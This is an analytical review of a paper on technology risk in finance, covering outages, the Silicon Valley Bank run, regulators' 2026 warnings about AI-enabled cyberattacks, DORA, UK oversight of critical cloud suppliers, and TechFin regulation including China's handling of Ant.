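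Citigroup had perhaps the most instructive failure. According to Allen, a glitch in May 2020 stopped the bank from promptly posting margin, the security that a trader must put up against possible losses on derivatives. A clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a trade, can sell off the positions of a member that does not pay. Citigroup's clearing house, ICE, gave it extra time, and the public did not learn of the incident for two years. Selling a large bank's positions during the pandemic could have pushed prices down for everyone else. The glitch was accidental, but it came at the kind of bad time that Danielsson and colleagues had in mind. Human judgement prevented damage here, and automated systems may leave less room for it.

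Only one event in these years led officials to treat the whole financial system as in danger, and it involved no technical failure. Silicon Valley Bank had put a large part of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. By comparison, Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost about $17 billion in deposits over ten days in 2008. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of 10 March. By the end of that weekend, the government had also closed Signature Bank and used a legal exception for systemic risk to guarantee all deposits at both banks.

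The run happened because the bank had bet on interest rates and depended on large uninsured deposits. Phones and online banking made it faster, and group chats helped to spread the alarm. Digitisation mattered because it took away the days in which officials might have found a buyer or arranged a loan. Danielsson and colleagues' account fits this better than the TechRisk article does. In the article's own framework, digitisation was a new source of an existing risk.

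### AI and the official view

In 2026 officials began to rank cyber risk much as the article had. In July the European Systemic Risk Board and the Bank of England each published a report on the risks that AI models pose to financial institutions, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). At the end of August Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He chairs the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that Bailey called cyber risk from the most advanced AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system and told firms to prepare for disruption at many of them at once. His reason was that AI changes the speed, scale and economics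 of an attack, according to Stanciuc's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (2026).

*When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the newest AI models can find serious weaknesses, write the code to exploit them and carry out multi-step attacks without human help. This reduces the skill, time and money that an attacker needs. The same models help defenders find weaknesses and respond to incidents, but the European Central Bank thinks attackers may gain more. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks*, this is because attacks are getting cheaper while protection is getting more expensive, banks have unequal access to the best models, and banks depend on outside providers.

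These changes weaken one part of the case Danielsson and colleagues made in 2016. If a sophisticated attack no longer takes the resources of a large state, more people can attempt one, and with more attempts, success depends less on luck. Most attacks would still come in ordinary times, when the system can absorb a great deal.

The pressure grew in October, when central banks were monitoring a global cyber threat and security agencies urged organisations to update their systems immediately or take them offline (Morina, 2026, *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*). Such a warning gives a bank an awkward choice, because it may have to stop a service itself to keep an attacker from doing so, but it is not evidence of a financial crisis. In December, Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls for "quick and dirty" answers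 and for action on poor patching by large technology companies.

Bailey's ranking is the best support the article's bolder claim has received, but it came six years later, largely because of AI models that did not exist when Arner and his coauthors wrote. "Most immediate" is also not quite the same as "most significant", since the danger likely to arrive first may not be the most harmful. The bolder claim looks wrong, or at least unproven, for 2020. It is a reasonable forecast for late 2026, though no event has yet borne it out.

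### Does technology belong under operational risk?

Arner and his coauthors claim on page 40 that technology risk is separate from operational risk, but their conclusion is inconsistent about this. On page 60 they call tech risk "another major form of risk, alongside the other traditional categories", then classify it as operational risk further down the page. Perhaps they mean that technology risk can remain a type of operational risk as long as regulators treat it as seriously as credit risk. That would be a sensible position, but regulators could give technology risk that priority without creating a new category.

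The idea of a separate category for technology risk is older than the article. Allen reports that when the Basel Committee, the international body that writes bank capital standards, first studied operational risk in 1998, some banks thought technological risk should be a separate category. The committee put it under operational risk and has kept it there. In its revised principles of 2021, the committee tells banks to run a robust programme for managing technology risk as part of managing operational risk. A companion set of principles on resilience, from the same year, covers cybersecurity and dependence on suppliers.

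Arner and his coauthors could have made more of a Basel working group's 2001 statement that its definition of operational risk "does not include systemic risk" and that it would set the capital charge accordingly. The 2021 principles still call for each bank's board to decide how much operational risk the bank is willing to bear. As Allen points out, they do not require the board to consider the other banks that the bank's failure might harm. So the complaint that the operational label hides the links between firms is fair.

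It is less clear what a new label would change. Arner and his coauthors object that the old label keeps capital charges small, but none of their seven recommendations is for a higher charge. A separate charge would also be hard to calculate. Under the Basel standard that took effect in January 2023, a bank calculates its operational risk charge from its income and ten years of losses, and a bank that has never had a catastrophic outage has no such loss to include. Eisenbach and colleagues cite an estimate that cyber risk could make up as much as a third of the operational losses a bank should allow for in a very bad year, but the data behind such estimates are thin, and attackers keep changing their methods.

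The clearest practical benefit of a separate category would be better record-keeping. Basel sorts operational losses into seven types of event, and technology losses fall under several of them. A theft by hackers counts as external fraud, an outage as "business disruption and system failures", and the lawsuits after a data breach probably as "clients, products and business practices". A single category would let a supervisor add these up. But its boundaries would be hard to settle, because almost everything a bank does now runs on a computer. Westpac's failure to report its transfers, for example, could go under technology or compliance, and a bank would prefer whichever cost it less.

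### Allen's alternative

Allen also wants to break up operational risk, but she would take out only two of its seven types, damage to physical assets and "business disruption and system failures". Nobody can measure either of these well. Banks have plenty of data on card fraud and clerks' mistakes, which are frequent and mostly small. A flood in a data centre or a collapse of core software is rare and possibly enormous, and past losses are a poor guide to the next one. Her scheme would put software bugs in the same group as hurricanes and leave theft by hackers with other kinds of fraud. TechRisk groups losses by cause, while Allen groups them by how regulators can deal with them, which seems more useful for writing rules.

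For these two types, Allen would drop the capital charges that depend on estimates of risk. Banks would instead fund themselves with more equity, for instance a fixed percentage of total assets, as a cushion against losses that no model predicted. The percentage would have to be high enough that banks did not end up with less capital than before. One drawback is that a flat buffer requires the same percentage of equity from careful and careless banks. Allen answers in part that banks have less control over operational risks than over their loans, so a charge tied to risk does little to change their behaviour.

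More equity would not restart a payment system, so supervisors would have to do most of the work. Allen calls this approach "macro-operational", by analogy with the macroprudential rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A fault can spread between banks through connected software even if neither owes the other anything. A system that keeps running with a fault may also spread more damage than one that stops. Allen cites a failure that set account balances to zero and left a database unable to record changes. The billing system then charged customers' cards repeatedly because it could not record that they had paid.

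A bank can make itself safer while making the financial system more fragile. Suppose several banks keep emergency copies of their data with the same cloud company. Each bank's recovery plan works if it is the only one that needs its copy, but if an attack hits them all, they may overload the company by trying to restore their data at once. A supervisor who checks the plans one at a time would miss this risk and approve them all.

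Allen would therefore have supervisors test banks' recovery plans together and require banks to report near misses as well as failures. Important banking software would have to meet minimum standards like those for aircraft software, whose developers must be able to trace each line of code to a design requirement. Allen also wants new emergency tools, since central banks built the existing ones to supply money, not to repair computers. She admits that these measures would make banking less efficient in the short run, and that bank regulators do not yet have enough people with the technical knowledge to carry them out.

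## What did the authors want regulators to do, and how much has been done?

Buckley and colleagues end their article with seven steps for regulators. Their more specific proposals, about cyberattacks, cloud companies and TechFins, appear earlier and are mostly more interesting because it is clearer what carrying them out would involve. Regulators have since done much of what the article recommends, especially about cloud companies. There is no evidence that the article prompted them, and many other people were urging similar changes.

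### The seven steps

1. *Rank technology risk with financial risk.* Supervisors and financial firms should each appoint a chief technology risk officer or someone equivalent, and that officer's report on cyber risk should be on the agenda whenever senior management meets.
2. *Build expertise in-house*, and set up groups of technical experts at global bodies such as the Financial Stability Board.
3. *Demand fuller reports* from firms on how they manage technology risk and how much money and staff they devote to it.
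4. *Inspect with technical staff*, who should talk to a firm's own technologists instead of its top managers or lawyers.
5. *Depoliticise cybersecurity* where it affects financial stability.
6. *Use RegTech*, because only people who use a technology understand what goes wrong with it.
7. *Harmonise countries' rules* on cyber risk and data, without letting rules that could affect stability become entrenched.

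The recommendation that firms have a technology risk officer is easy to check, but it would be hard to prove that a regulator had failed to "continually seek to harmonise" its policies.

The idea of a responsible officer in each firm was not new, since New York's rule on security officers dates from 2017. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, instead makes a firm's board ultimately responsible for technology risk and requires all but the smallest firms to have an independent control function oversee it. This is probably better than creating a new job title, because a board can too easily leave technology risk to the officer with that title. The first step also calls for a chief technology risk officer inside the supervisor itself, which is a more unusual idea, and DORA does not require one.

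Firms now report much more, though not quite what Arner and his coauthors wanted. They asked for budgets and staff numbers, which are a poor guide to safety because a bank may spend heavily just to keep old systems running. DORA instead requires firms to report major incidents and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The European authorities used these registers as a starting point for deciding which suppliers were critical, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a notice from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

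DORA also requires the teams that examine critical suppliers to have technical expertise, which is close to the fourth step. Hiring enough technical experts is harder, and in 2024 Allen still thought that bank regulators had too few.

On harmonisation, DORA gave EU member states a single set of rules for finance in place of many, and in 2025 the Financial Stability Board published a common format for reporting incidents, which countries are not required to use. The article does not discuss a tension in its seventh step, which is that harmonising rules tends to entrench them, because a rule is very hard to change once many countries have agreed on it.

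### A Red Cross for cyberattacks

For the fifth step, Arner and his coauthors want to build on the informal networks of emergency teams. The largest network, FIRST, had more than 490 teams from 92 countries by 2019. To overcome the mistrust that can isolate a team, they suggest a neutral coordinator modelled on the International Committee of the Red Cross. It would be confidential and impartial, work with independent national branches, and track threats that might spread between countries. They hope this would keep a minimum of cooperation going in times of upheaval. They also want international exercises that include FinTech firms, partly to settle in advance who would be liable for losses.

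The comparison with the Red Cross is not very close. Governments let Red Cross delegates into their prisons partly because what the delegates learn there has little military value. An unknown flaw in banking software is a potential weapon, and a government that reports it gives up the chance to use it. The Red Cross also has a role under the Geneva Conventions, while a cyber coordinator would start without any such treaty. The coordinator's files would also attract hackers. In January 2022 the Red Cross disclosed that hackers had accessed the personal data of more than 515,000 people. Arner and his coauthors admit that hostile states may rule out cooperation altogether, although a neutral body would be most useful between such states.

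Several existing organisations do part of the job, but none is neutral, global and devoted to finance. FS-ISAC, which belongs to the financial industry, passes warnings between firms in many countries. The G7's group of cyber experts has run cross-border exercises, but its members are all allies. In 2024 the EU's financial authorities began to set up a framework for coordinating their response to a systemic cyber incident, but it covers only Europe. The CyberPeace Institute, founded in Geneva in 2019, may be the closest in its aims, though it mainly helps charities.

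Events have supported the authors' account of the problem more than their proposed solution. FIRST, an informal network of technicians, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. A formal body that handled governments' secrets would probably find it even harder to stay out of politics.

### Three clouds for every bank

Arner and his coauthors consider two ways to deal with dependence on cloud companies. One is to spread the risk through a law requiring every financial firm to keep mirrored servers at three unrelated providers. These servers would hold the same data and could take over from each other.

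They raise this only as a possibility, and mostly discuss objections to it. It would cost more and slow systems down. Each extra copy of the data gives outsiders another place to break in and employees another chance to steal or alter something. The copies might also differ. If one of a broker's three data streams doesn't match the other two, the broker has to decide which to trust with a multi-billion-dollar trade. Engineers often settle such cases by majority vote, but this works only if the sources are independent, and two streams might ultimately come from the same faulty supplier. Mirroring also doesn't protect against altered records, since it copies those too.

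The authors' last objection, that the market is too concentrated to offer much choice, is probably the most serious. Suppose there are four big cloud companies and each serves a quarter of all banks. If a diversification rule made every bank use three of the four, each company would serve three-quarters of the banks on average. A breakdown at one company would no longer stop any bank, provided the switch to the other servers worked, but a thief who got into one company could reach the data of three times as many banks.

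Some firms choose to use several cloud providers anyway. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that Form3, a British payments technology company, runs its services on several clouds at the same time. DORA allows financial firms to adopt a strategy of using several suppliers but does not require it.

### Supervising the suppliers

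Regulators could also supervise the cloud companies directly. Arner and his coauthors report a growing discussion about whether to regulate these companies as systemically important infrastructure, like payment systems, but they don't quite recommend it. The EU and Britain have since done something similar, though with lighter rules than payment systems face.

In November 2025 the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities placed 19 suppliers under direct oversight. They include cloud companies, data centres, networks and suppliers of specialist financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a law firm's summary. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among them, along with European companies such as SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

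One of the three authorities takes the lead for each supplier. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier obstructs it, for example by withholding information, it can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. A supplier does not face these penalties for rejecting a recommendation, but national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using its service.

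Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries of foreign companies. The worry is reasonable, because a European subsidiary may sign the contracts while the equipment that fails is elsewhere. Both of the big Amazon outages, in 2017 and 2025, began in Virginia.

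Britain's rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to nobody until the Treasury named the first critical third parties. From 13 July 2026, they covered the local or regional companies of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury had found that two-thirds of British firms relied on these four companies' cloud services, according to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* (2026). On 17 November, it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. The Treasury expects the total to stay small, though the government's July announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, notes that the law sets no limit.

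The legal test resembles the idea of "too connected to fail". The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, lets the Treasury designate a supplier only if it believes a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how essential the services are and how many and what kinds of firms use them, but the Act does not require it to consider the supplier's own size.

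The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the supplier together. They can make rules for it, order it to do or stop doing something, and commission outside experts to report on it. Investigators can enter its premises with a warrant. If the supplier breaks the rules, the regulators can censure it publicly, or limit or ban the services it provides to financial firms. This part of the Act does not itself provide for fines, but the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* lists the Bank's policy on financial penalties under enforcement.

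Regulators may use the ban only if doing so will not threaten financial stability. Suppliers are listed because the financial system cannot easily do without them, so the ban is hardest to use against the most important ones. Regulators could still ban new contracts or restrict a single service, but an order to fix a problem is likely to be more useful than either. The Act makes such orders easier to obey, because a supplier that follows one in good faith is not liable for damages for any resulting harm if regulators gave the order to reduce a threat to the financial system.

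Banks in Britain remain responsible for their own suppliers, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. The new regime therefore adds to the outsourcing rules that Arner and his coauthors thought hopeless. It may make the banks' responsibility easier to meet, because suppliers must now keep their customers informed during major incidents. In the earlier consultation, suppliers tried to limit their costs, while financial firms asked for more accountability and information, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Regulators have not yet settled who will pay for the oversight or how much, and consultation responses are due by 19 January 2027.

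### Aladdin, AI and the United States

BlackRock's designation almost certainly brings Aladdin, the article's main example of shared software, under oversight. The Treasury designates whole companies, in this case BlackRock Financial Management, Inc., but the oversight covers only their systemic services, such as "certain technology platforms". Wraight's report does not quote the Treasury as naming Aladdin, but BlackRock's statement on the designation was about its 20 years of supplying technology to financial institutions through Aladdin.

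Even so, the regime addresses only one of Aladdin's two dangers, that the service might break down. It covers only the resilience of services, so any protection against users all selling at once would have to come from other rules.

The EU did not put BlackRock on its list. One likely reason is that DORA exempts financial firms that supply technology to other financial firms. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, the exemption is meant to avoid regulating the same company twice. But regulators carrying out ordinary supervision of an asset manager may give little attention to the software it sells to competitors.

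AI suppliers are the next candidates for designation. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. None of the nine companies named so far mainly develops AI models, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to them. A Bank of England and FCA survey found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems at British financial firms, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

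The article does not mention that the United States already had a form of direct supervision. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal bank regulators examine work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank were doing it itself. In 2019 Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. This power depends on the service and the bank that uses it, not on a judgement about which suppliers are critical to the whole system.

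In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators, can place a systemically important nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. In March 2026 it proposed new guidance on when to do so, and BlackRock (2026) responded in a comment letter. But the law defines a nonbank financial company as one that gets at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities or has at least 85% of its assets in them. Amazon and Microsoft fall far below both thresholds, even though many banks depend on them.

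### How to regulate a TechFin

The article's most detailed proposals are about TechFins. Because the usual balance-sheet thresholds can miss these firms, Arner and his coauthors want thresholds based on data, such as the number of data points a firm holds or whether it has data on a significant share of the population. They would also make gathering and analysing financial data a regulated activity, with light rules at first and stricter ones as the firm grew.

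Counting data points would not work well, because recording a phone's location every few seconds produces far more data points than a record of loan defaults but is much less useful to a lender. The share of the population is a better measure, although it would include supermarkets and phone companies that have no interest in finance. The authors' other test avoids both problems by considering whether the TechFin is the main route to customers for one important bank, or for several banks that are important together.

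A TechFin that met this test would have to show that it was "fit and proper", as the people who run banks must, and that it had the resources to keep the service going. Arner and his coauthors would then add stronger measures:

- *Quarantine.* The financial business would have its own legal entity, computer systems and capital, including enough money for an orderly clean-up, and would be separate in each country or market.
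- *Emergency control.* Regulators could shut the business down while preserving customers' data, or appoint a commissioner to run it in the public interest.
- *Continued access to data.* The financial arm rarely owns the data it depends on. It would therefore need a contract with its parent that kept the data coming for a certain period even if the financial arm went bankrupt.
- *Open data.* As a crisis measure only, regulators could make a very large firm share its data with others, so that a commissioner did not have to run it forever.

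The data contract is the cleverest of these, because ordinary plans for failing banks deal with money and might overlook data. It protects against the failure of the financial arm but is much less certain to help if the parent fails. The quarantine would be expensive, as the authors concede, because separate systems in every country give up much of what makes a TechFin cheap. With open data, other firms can use the data only if everyone has already agreed on formats, security and customers' consent, and nobody could arrange all that during a crisis. An emergency open data measure would therefore need most of the same arrangements as a permanent one.

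Some regulators have tried thresholds based on users or transactions instead of the balance sheet, though not to protect financial stability. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, uses 45 million monthly users as one of its tests for a dominant platform. In 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to supervise payment apps that handled more than 50 million transactions a year, but Congress cancelled it in 2025.

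### What China did with Ant

By June 2020, soon after the article was published, customers owed about 2.15 trillion yuan on loans made through Ant's platform. According to its prospectus, Ant kept only about 2% of this on its own balance sheet, and banks and other investors held the rest. Arner and his coauthors had warned about just this kind of firm, whose accounts gave almost no idea of its importance to lending.

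On 3 November 2020 the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant had expected to raise more than $34 billion, a world record. In April 2021 China's central bank announced what Ant had to do:

- put all its financial business into a supervised financial holding company;
- remove improper links between Alipay's payment service and its consumer loans;
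- end its "monopoly" on information and follow the rules on credit reporting;
- shrink the Yu'e Bao fund.

Jack Ma, Ant's founder, gave up control of the company in January 2023. That July regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan and announced that they had dealt with most of the problems.

The holding company resembles the quarantine in the article, and the demands about credit data make the handling of that data itself a subject of regulation. But the central bank's published demands did not include a plan for access to data in bankruptcy or open data in a crisis. China also did not adopt a threshold based on data. Whether its 2020 rules on financial holding companies apply to a group still depends mainly on the value of the group's financial assets, although the central bank can also apply them to smaller groups.

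Chinese regulators evidently had wide enough discretion to stop Ant without a new threshold. They used it less than two weeks after Ma criticised them in a public speech, so it is hard to tell how much of the intervention was about financial risk. In a country where a company can challenge its regulator in court, officials would need clearer legal grounds to step in so late and so forcefully. That is probably the best argument for the authors' proposal to write the thresholds down before a TechFin becomes too big to fail.
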